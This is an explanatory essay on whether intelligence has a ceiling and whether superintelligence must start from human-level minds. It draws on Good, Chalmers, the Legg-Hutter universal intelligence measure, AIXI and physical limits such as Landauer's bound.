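# Is There an Upper Limit to Intelligence, and Must Superintelligence Start from Human-Level Minds?

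## What a ceiling on intelligence and a human-level start would mean

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have debated the prospect since at least the 1960s, and two questions keep coming up. One is whether intelligence has an upper limit and, if so, how far below it humans are. The other is whether a superintelligence can only come from minds that are already about as able as people.

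Superintelligence is often compared to humans as humans are compared to dogs. Anyone who accepts this analogy assumes that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. If it can go only slightly beyond, the best possible machine would be more like a very good expert who works quickly. And if only a human-level mind can start the process of improvement that leads to superintelligence, a machine well short of that level could never become superintelligent on its own.

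### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Both questions come from a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition when they quote the passage.

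Good describes a single step, in which an ultraintelligent machine designs a better one. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the explosion comes from repeating that step. The step can be repeated only if there is still a better machine to design.

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the argument out more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split it into three premises, so that a critic has to say which one fails:

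1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Amplification: if there is AI of that sort, there will soon be AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the other two. All three make an exception for "defeaters", which are disasters, lack of interest, deliberate prevention and anything else that stops a system from using its design abilities.

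Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, which has the same main title, *The Singularity*, Chalmers moved the evolutionary argument into a supporting role. One reason is that humans would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved no matter how much luck it took, so its evolution here is weak evidence that the process is easy.

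The extension premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI, because some methods are easier to improve than others. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds all the time, but, as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks different, because engineers can usually improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

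The case for amplification is Good's argument in the form of an induction. It assumes that each system can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by a fixed ratio. At 10% per generation, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. This assumption depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis might be false. If a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

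A ceiling would break the amplification premise if it lay below the level Chalmers specifies, which is as far above humans as humans are above mice. If it lay at human level, it would break the extension premise too. But the shrinking gains in the last example stop the explosion even without a ceiling, because this line of designers never reaches the better systems that are possible. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised this kind of objection in one of the commentaries. Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum size for each step. That is true, but the dispute then becomes whether steps of that size will keep coming. Chalmers also said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

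The argument starts at human level because its other two premises build on the equivalence premise. Chalmers does not think the conclusion requires that starting point. In principle, the process could start with a system far below human level, provided that it could improve itself or design better systems, which could then do the same. In practice, Chalmers adds, humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way, and it is not obvious that anything less intelligent can.

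### Where to set the bar for superintelligence

Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass any one person. Chalmers's requires it to be as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, which is hard to check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a definition that is closer to a test. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to finish about ten times faster or more. Even ten thousand experts would do 100,000 years of skilled work in that time, and the superintelligence would have to outperform them in about one year.

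The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The machine must also outperform the experts on virtually all tasks of human interest, so AlphaGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level but does nothing else, does not qualify. Human-level AI, on the report's definition, has roughly the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system at expert level on all such tasks falls between human-level AI and superintelligence.

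A ceiling could be below one of these thresholds and above another. If individual minds could be only a little more intelligent than Einstein, Chalmers's third premise would be false, yet a large and fast team of such minds might still pass the DeepMind test. So it helps to separate three ways a machine might outperform people: speed, numbers and quality. It might think much as a person does but faster, many copies of it might share the work, or it might have better thoughts, of a kind that people would not reach just by working longer or in bigger teams.

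In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examines whether greater speed or numbers would mean greater intelligence. If an agent and its surroundings speed up equally, only the pace of its behaviour changes. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Hutter also notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the outcome is.

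A large enough speed advantage can still look much like higher-quality intelligence from outside. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. That is a speed-up of about 158 million times, before counting the hundreds of people, and Chalmers compares the resulting gap to the one between a human and a dog, if not a mouse. Genewein and colleagues expect digital systems to improve in several ways at once as hardware improves. Such systems can take in several books within seconds, copy themselves with their memories intact and pool what each copy learns. The researchers also count a collective of millions of instances as one superintelligence. A ceiling on quality near the human level would therefore not necessarily rule out superintelligence by the DeepMind test, although it would make the dog analogy much harder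 to defend.

### Ceilings that systems reach, and ceilings they only approach

A ceiling is a level of intelligence that no system of a stated kind can exceed. Ord lists limits that might stop an intelligence explosion at very different levels. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge, and could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage. Lower limits apply to what intelligence can do with the resources of one solar system, with silicon chips, with neural networks or with the available training data. The explosion might even stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. If progress with neural networks stopped tomorrow, that would be evidence of a limit on neural networks, but perhaps not on other kinds of system.

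Hutter uses games to show how intelligence could be limited. Tic-tac-toe has optimal strategies, and once a program has learned one by playing against itself, extra intelligence doesn't help. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that search is infeasible, so players can keep getting closer to perfect chess without reaching it. Hutter allows that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. The real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit. If its richness is unlimited, intelligence may have no upper bound, though Hutter does not think that follows.

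Tic-tac-toe is like a scale with a maximum score of 1 that a player can reach. Chess is more like the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. An open-ended world would be like 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no maximum. The second case causes confusion in arguments because "there is a limit" and "there is always a better system" are both true of it. This case also applies to the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of general intelligence whose top scorer is an idealised agent that no computer could run.

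Chalmers also raises the possibility of a local peak, which people could mistake for a ceiling. A process that improves by small steps may reach a point where every small change makes things worse, even though much better designs exist. Human intelligence might be such a peak. Designers can sometimes jump straight to a better design, and Chalmers thinks they are less likely to get stuck because minds can vary along so many dimensions.

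### If intelligence is not one quantity

Everything so far has treated intelligence as a line with more at one end and less at the other. Suppose instead that abilities differ in kind, and that only three agents are possible, with these scores out of ten on two tasks:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

No agent beats another on both tasks, so A, B and C are all unsurpassed, but none of them is the best. Choosing a single winner requires deciding how much each task counts. With equal weights, B comes first with an average of 7, against 6 for each of the others. If Task 1 gets four-fifths of the weight, A wins with 7.8, and if Task 2 gets that weight, C wins.

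The writer Kevin Kelly thinks actual minds are like this. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because there is no single measure of it. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it has other abilities that are weak by human standards. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argues that designers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so specialists will outperform a machine that does everything.

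In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them, so any single score depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. (The AI researcher François Chollet would base the score on how efficiently a system learns new abilities.) Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and they expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and oddly bad at others. The AI of 2026 fits that description reasonably well. It has proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The paper's examples of its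 weaknesses are everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity.

Their point about weights seems right, but it weakens the idea of superintelligence less than Kelly supposes. If we added a fourth agent to the table that scored 10 on both tasks, it would beat A, B and C under every possible weighting, so we could rank it first without a scale of general intelligence. A system that far exceeds people on nearly all tasks would be superior in the same way. The web page *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which warns against building such systems, makes this argument. It grants that intelligence is not a single quantity but points out that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is still clear.

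Chalmers also shows that the explosion argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build still better programmers. It also needs other abilities that people care about, such as some kinds of reasoning, to increase along with that capacity. Whether they would is an open question, though Chalmers thinks it more likely for scientific ability than for happiness.

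The remaining part of Kelly's objection is the trade-off between abilities, which may mean that the agent with two tens cannot exist. But a system that contained both A and C, and passed each task to the better one, would already score 9 and 9, though it would need enough computing power to run both. Trade-offs matter most when the budget is fixed, and AI budgets have not been fixed. This does not settle the matter, because the combined system might still fail at problems that require both abilities at once.

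We can then ask about a ceiling one task at a time, and about headroom, the distance between human ability and the ceiling on that task. Kelly partly does this. He argues in the same essay that every dimension of thought must have a limit, since temperature, speed and other physical quantities have one, and then asks what evidence there is "that the limit is not us". The comparison with physical quantities does little to answer that question, because knowing that a quantity has a limit doesn't show how close humans are to it. The speed of light, for example, is about thirty million times a sprinter's speed.

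### Bounds that depend on the scale

Measuring one task at a time does not remove every difficulty, because the same abilities can have an upper bound on one scale and none on another. Hutter gives the basic trick. Let *I* be a measure of playing strength at chess that runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect play. Now measure the same players by

1/(1 − *I*).

On the new scale, a player at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. As *I* approaches 1, the new score goes to infinity, though the players and their order stay the same. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, since a player at 0.999 does not seem a hundred times as intelligent as one at 0.9.

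Ord gives a practical version of the same formula. Its two scales are the percentage of correct answers and the mean time between failures, a common engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that is 99% correct fails once in 100 tasks, and one that is 99.9% correct fails once in 1,000. The percentage can never pass 100, but the time between failures has no upper limit and is infinite at perfect reliability. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations gave an infinite value that was found decades later to come from the choice of coordinates.

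Which scale is better? It depends on what someone wants the system for. Take a job of 1,000 steps in which any single mistake ruins the result, and assume that mistakes are independent of one another:

| Correct per step | Steps per failure, on average | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |

The whole table spans less than one percentage point, but for this job that is the difference between useless and dependable. Humans could therefore be 99% of the way to the ceiling on a task and still leave a great deal of room for improvement.

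Chess ratings show a milder effect. In the Elo system, a given difference in points always corresponds to the same odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. If programs gain the same number of Elo points every year, progress is linear in Elo but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord notes that people have called progress in chess "only linear" without saying that they had chosen the scale on which it is linear. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, so it grows without bound whenever the odds do. Switching between the two therefore changes the apparent pace of progress but cannot create or remove a ceiling, whereas Hutter's formula can, because it stretches a finite interval into an infinite one.

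Rescaling a measure of intelligence without changing the order of systems alters the size of the gaps between them, but not whether some possible system is unsurpassed or every system has a better one above it. Claims that a ceiling exists can therefore be quite definite, but claims that humans are close to it or far from it mean little until someone names the task and the unit. Chalmers likewise accepts that the explosion argument almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure even if it succeeds on another, but he answers that only measures close to the ordinary idea of intelligence are of interest.

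### Four claims about the starting point

People who say that superintelligence must start from human level may have any of four things in mind.

- The creator claim is that only a mind of at least human level could create a superintelligence.
- The material claim is that a superintelligence must be built out of human minds or what they produced, such as human text.
- The passage claim is that a system must match humans in every field before it can far exceed them overall.
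- The threshold claim is that AI can sustain its own improvement only once it reaches human level.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. For example, perhaps only people could build the first superintelligence, but they might do it without using human text or producing anything like a human mind along the way. Good's writings touch on several of the claims without separating them. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, Good says that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. This partly expresses the creator claim and, perhaps to a lesser extent, the material claim. Good then leaves the design of all later machines to machines, and declines to guess what principles they will use.

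A quantity that grows smoothly from below the human level to above it must cross that level, which makes the passage claim seem almost a matter of arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel respond that a climber heading for a mountain's summit must pass the three-quarter mark but need not take the path other climbers took. They also doubt that intelligence has any such marks. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of two tasks. A machine could go from scores of 3 and 1 to 20 and 4, then to 20 and 20. It would pass the human score on each task without ever resembling the person.

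*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) contains an early claim similar to the threshold claim. In it, the explosion begins once people have a machine that is "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one. The quoted passage does not require that machine to reach human level.

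## The most intelligent agent that theory allows

In one mathematical theory, intelligence has an upper limit, which an imaginary agent called AIXI reaches. Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal learner for any environment that a computer could simulate. The limit applies to all agents, including those that no machine could run, so it may be far above anything anyone could build.

### How the score works

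A ceiling requires a way of ranking agents. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.)

On each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The reward makes the goal part of the environment, so ordinary chess and chess played to lose are different environments. Legg and Hutter require the rewards in each environment to add up to no more than 1. They also include only computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate, but they allow chance events such as coin flips.

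The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, and Σ means a sum over every computable environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and it determines the weight of μ in the sum. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

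K measures complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long, but a short program can print it with a loop, so its K is low. A trillion random bits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself.

Simple environments count for more partly because there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights would not add up to a finite total. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an IQ question that asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next number is 58. IQ tests count 10 as the right answer because its rule is simpler.

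The score ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher because it can exploit some pattern in almost any environment.

### How AIXI predicts and plans

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It chooses its actions as follows:

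1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K).
2. After each turn, it multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A hypothesis that ruled out the latest observation drops to zero.
3. For each action it could take next, AIXI works through every possible future and averages the total reward over the remaining hypotheses. It assumes that its later actions will also be the best available.
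4. It takes the action with the highest average, and the cycle begins again.

AIXI experiments without a separate instruction to do so. An action that earns nothing now may reveal which hypothesis is right, and the average in step 3 includes the extra reward that this knowledge should bring later. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI explores only when the information looks useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

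The proof that no agent scores higher than AIXI is short, because the score uses the same weights that AIXI starts with. An agent's score is the reward it can expect in an environment picked at random according to those weights, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expected reward. The weights match because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI's equations.

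So this ceiling follows from a definition, not from studies of intelligent systems. It matters only to the extent that the score measures what people mean by intelligence.

### Best on average, not best everywhere

Suppose only two environments count. They look the same at first, and in each the agent makes one irreversible choice between left and right. Environment A has a weight of 0.5 and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Environment B has a weight of 0.25 and gives the opposite rewards.

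| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goes right | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.375 |

No agent can earn the full reward in both environments and score 0.75, because nothing it could observe before the choice would distinguish A from B. The best possible score is therefore 0.5, which AIXI gets by going left. If AIXI is in B, it earns nothing, while a much simpler agent that always goes right earns the full reward.

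Now suppose that the agent chooses twice and each choice is worth half the reward. AIXI goes left first. If it gets no reward, it must be in B, so it goes right the second time. It earns 1 in A and 0.5 in B, for a score of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. With ten choices, its score would be 0.725. An agent that can learn from its mistakes therefore loses little through ignorance, though it can lose everything if its first mistake is final.

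In another example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent choice, because it is most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

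In some environments, an agent's skill makes no difference to its reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a "heaven" that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and a "hell" that never gives any. A computer can simulate both, so both count towards the score. Every agent, including AIXI, therefore scores above 0 and below 1.

### Approaching a maximum that no program can reach

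The most obvious objection to AIXI is that nobody can run it. Finding K requires being sure that no shorter program gives the same result. But some shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them in advance. Even if K were known, working through every possible future would be hopeless in practice.

No program can compute AIXI exactly, even with unlimited time. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this weaker method works for a version of AIXI that is allowed a small error, but not for AIXI itself.

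AIXI is therefore even further out of reach than the perfect chess player in Hutter's comparison of games, which would need only enough time and computing power. Whether intelligence has an upper limit in Hutter's open-ended world remains unclear. The score has a maximum even though its environments can be arbitrarily complex, but that maximum may not limit what agents can do with a small advantage.

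Programs can still get as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this for a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. A program could use a lookup table of what AIXI would do in every situation during the first few turns, and then act arbitrarily. If each turn counts half as much as the one before, everything after the twentieth turn is worth less than a millionth of the total, so a table for 20 turns would bring the program within a millionth of the maximum. The table would need about a million entries with two possible responses per turn, and about 10³⁸ with a hundred.

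The proof shows that the right table exists but gives no general method for filling it in. It also follows that for any computer program, another has a higher score, so no program is the most intelligent.

Legg and Hutter reply to the objection by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. Similarly, a tester could generate many environments at random, try an agent in each and weight the results by program length. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test does something like this for letter sequences, replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. One item asks what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g), and the test has given reasonable results with people. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011),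 Legg and Veness tried to turn the full score into a practical test, a task they call "not straightforward".

That seems a good defence of the score, and an upper limit doesn't have to be reachable. But it doesn't establish the upper limit for machines with a fixed amount of computing power. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition, so an impossibly large lookup table counts as intelligent if it gets results. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed for brute-force approximations of AIXI grows very rapidly for steady gains in intelligence. Physical limits on computing may stop real machines long before they get near AIXI's score.

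### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For K, the language comes from a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program (a universal Turing machine). Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two.

The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, but it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. A 20-bit difference in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the left-or-right example, using a machine on which B has the shorter program would be enough to change the winner. If the two weights swapped, the agent that goes right would score 0.5, and the former winner would score 0.25.

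Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get by picking a computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and constructing a machine that gives a large weight to one extra environment. This environment looks normal while the agent does nothing, but once the agent does anything else, it never gives another reward. An AIXI built on that machine does nothing, unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. It can never learn that acting wouldn't end its rewards, because it could learn this only by acting. Leike and Hutter call such a starting set of weights a "dogmatic prior". One such prior would make AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, while random guessing would get half right.

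An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is based on another. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score almost as high as possible if the person who defines the score picks a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as every other in all computable environments, so we cannot avoid the weights by finding an agent like the earlier one with two tens. Whenever two agents act differently in the same situation, some environment gives full reward for one action and nothing for the other. The argument from superiority on every task therefore works only for a limited set of tasks, such as those that people care about. That restriction seems reasonable for superintelligence,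 since few people would think less of a system for failing in an environment that penalizes sensible actions.

Legg and Hutter accepted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Nobody has found a convincing way to single out a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the procedure never produces a final ranking. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

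Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a modified version of AIXI, eventually performs as well as possible on average over time, whichever machine it starts from. It achieves this partly by taking actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap where its actions no longer make any difference and every action is therefore optimal.

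The objection shows that AIXI is not the most intelligent agent in an absolute sense. There is still an upper limit, because every choice of machine has a maximum score. The choice determines which agent has that score and how far below it the others are.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) goes further, arguing that claims about the intelligence of software alone cannot be objective because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Bennett treats the agent as part of its environment and replaces simplicity with "weakness", a preference for rules that are no more specific than necessary. This gives a rival upper bound on intelligence, which is also unattainable in practice because real systems can represent only a finite number of distinctions. Bennett infers that advanced AI will be safer and more limited than other theorists have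 supposed, but we cannot tell how limited it will be just from the existence of an unreachable bound.

### If every environment counted equally

Another objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and others, which show, roughly, that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given the same weight. For example, there are eight sequences of three bits, and two of them begin with 0, 0. One of those two ends in 0 and the other in 1, so if all eight are equally likely, seeing the first two bits doesn't help predict the last, and any guess will be right half the time. Similarly, in the left-or-right example, going left and going right give the same score if A and B have equal weights.

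If intelligence worked this way, all agents would be equally intelligent, so none would be the most intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply to their score because it gives some environments more weight than others. In their scheme, 0, 0, 0 typically has a shorter program than 0, 0, 1, so an agent that expects the pattern to continue has an advantage. They allow that a more general theorem might one day prove a limit on how well computable agents can score, though they knew of none. They add that if people scored above such a limit, that would prove that something in human thought is not computable.

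The reply works, but it makes the ceiling depend on the assumption, drawn from Occam's razor, that simple environments deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this assumption. The actual world does seem to contain many regularities that learners can use, and a measure that ignored them would treat human learning as worthless. This is a reason to favour some kind of regularity over none, but it doesn't justify the exact weights 2^(−K).

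### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains AIXI, including one with a second AIXI. It also treats itself as separate from its environment, a bit like someone playing a video game.

This matters for prediction as well as for self-knowledge, because AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the true environment is on its list. Suppose two agents try to predict each other, and each has a list of strategies the other might use. The first agent's best response may not be on the second agent's list. If we add it, the second agent's best response may change to one that isn't on the first agent's list, and so on. For the guarantee to hold for both agents, each list has to include the strategy that the other agent works out from its own list.

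Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues offer a solution. Their agents form hypotheses about whole universes that include the agents themselves, so each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. To stop the regress, the proposal uses an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device itself. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The device allows the agents' hypotheses to include worlds with other agents like themselves.

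The change affects which behaviour counts as best. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect. An agent in the new framework treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, and cooperates. If mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each copy and mutual defection is worth 1, an agent that is perfectly rational by the classical standard gets 1, while an agent in the new framework gets 3.

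Serious problems remain. The new agents are not computable either, and they agree partly because the theory requires them all to consult the same imaginary device. Dogmatic beliefs can become harder to escape, because an agent may treat its own departure from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how such an agent could safely rewrite itself, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

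*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) takes a more down-to-earth approach, modelling the agent as a computation that the environment runs within a finite part of the world. The agent can have any finite capacity, but the world's capacity is unlimited, so the world is always bigger than the agent. This resembles Hutter's open-ended case more than his chess example. There is always room for a larger agent, though it need not be much better at achieving its goals.

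### What the theory supports now

Legg and Hutter both worked on the 2026 DeepMind report, which treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence, but they say it is best only on average under its weighting. They also claim that, on average over all computable environments, its prediction method learns from data more efficiently than any other.

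The report compares AIXI with a method of training AI, not with a finished model. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so a fair comparison would give AIXI the same text first. Even then, a specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI is guaranteed to win only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

The theory now supports a tentative argument about current AI. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, and a model that predicts well can also compress text well. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this training is a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. Adding planning to such a predictor would give it something like AIXI's two main parts. The researchers think this gives some reason to believe that current methods could lead to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical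 obstacle. But they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of progress in AI.

The report is less convincing on the choice of reference machine. It says that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. The choice is irrelevant in the limit for prediction, but Leike and Hutter had shown eleven years earlier that an acting agent can keep its initial bias forever. As a remedy, the report suggests training on plenty of data from sources of interest, which amounts to choosing the weights to suit our world. That may well be the right choice for engineers, but it makes the measure of intelligence depend on someone's interests.

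### Where humans might be on the scale

Nobody can calculate a person's Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they are unsure about more complex ones because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. They also wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might already compare well with people on this measure.

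In his 2012 paper, Hutter considers whether humans are already close to the upper limit of intelligence. Behaviour that once looked irrational often turns out to make sense when we identify the right goal, so perhaps people are nearly optimal at achieving their goals. Hutter doubts it but says he "cannot rule it out either". He sees no good argument that humans are near the limit even of what biology could produce. The theory provides no evidence either way, but by extrapolation from worms, dogs and humans he finds much more intelligent machines plausible.

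Even if we knew the distance, it would be hard to interpret. Leike and Hutter describe a choice of machine that gives almost all the weight to a single environment, where the agent's first action leads to heaven or hell. That one action determines whether an agent scores below 0.001 or above 0.999. Conversely, Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI's level, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survives or holds power, as split seconds decide a race.

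Hutter also says that if humans were near the limit, superintelligent machines would differ from people mainly in their speed and in how much information they had. We could record what they did, play it back in slow motion and understand it, as long as our recording technology could keep up.

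## Limits from physics, computation and missing information

AIXI compares every possible future before each action, and the theory sets no limit on the computation this requires. A physical mind needs energy to think, has to wait for signals to cross it, and learns about the world only by observing it. Physics therefore limits how much computing any mind can do. Most of these limits are far above the human brain's capacity, but on some tasks more computing adds very little ability.

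### The energy needed to erase a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that a computer cannot erase information without producing heat. When it resets a bit to 0, it destroys the record of whether the bit was 0 or 1 before. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that this information has to go somewhere, and that it ends up in the random motion of molecules. The least energy that erasing one bit can turn into heat is

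*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The human brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at Landauer's minimum. Real neurons use far more energy than this minimum. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) puts the energy of one nerve impulse at about 8 billion times the minimum for a bit. Sending one bit across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes more than 100,000 times the minimum, according to *Information thermodynamics* (2024).

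These ratios do not show how efficiently the brain thinks, because nobody knows how much of its activity thinking requires. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives two very different answers. In one simple model, a neuron loses about one bit of information each time it fires. If 100 billion neurons fire about once a second, erasing that much information needs less than a billionth of a watt, so the brain's 20 watts is nearly 100 billion times the minimum. At the other extreme, if every detail of the electrical activity at each synapse matters, simulating it takes about 1.2 million operations per second per synapse. Even at Landauer's minimum, 20 watts could power only about ten times that rate.

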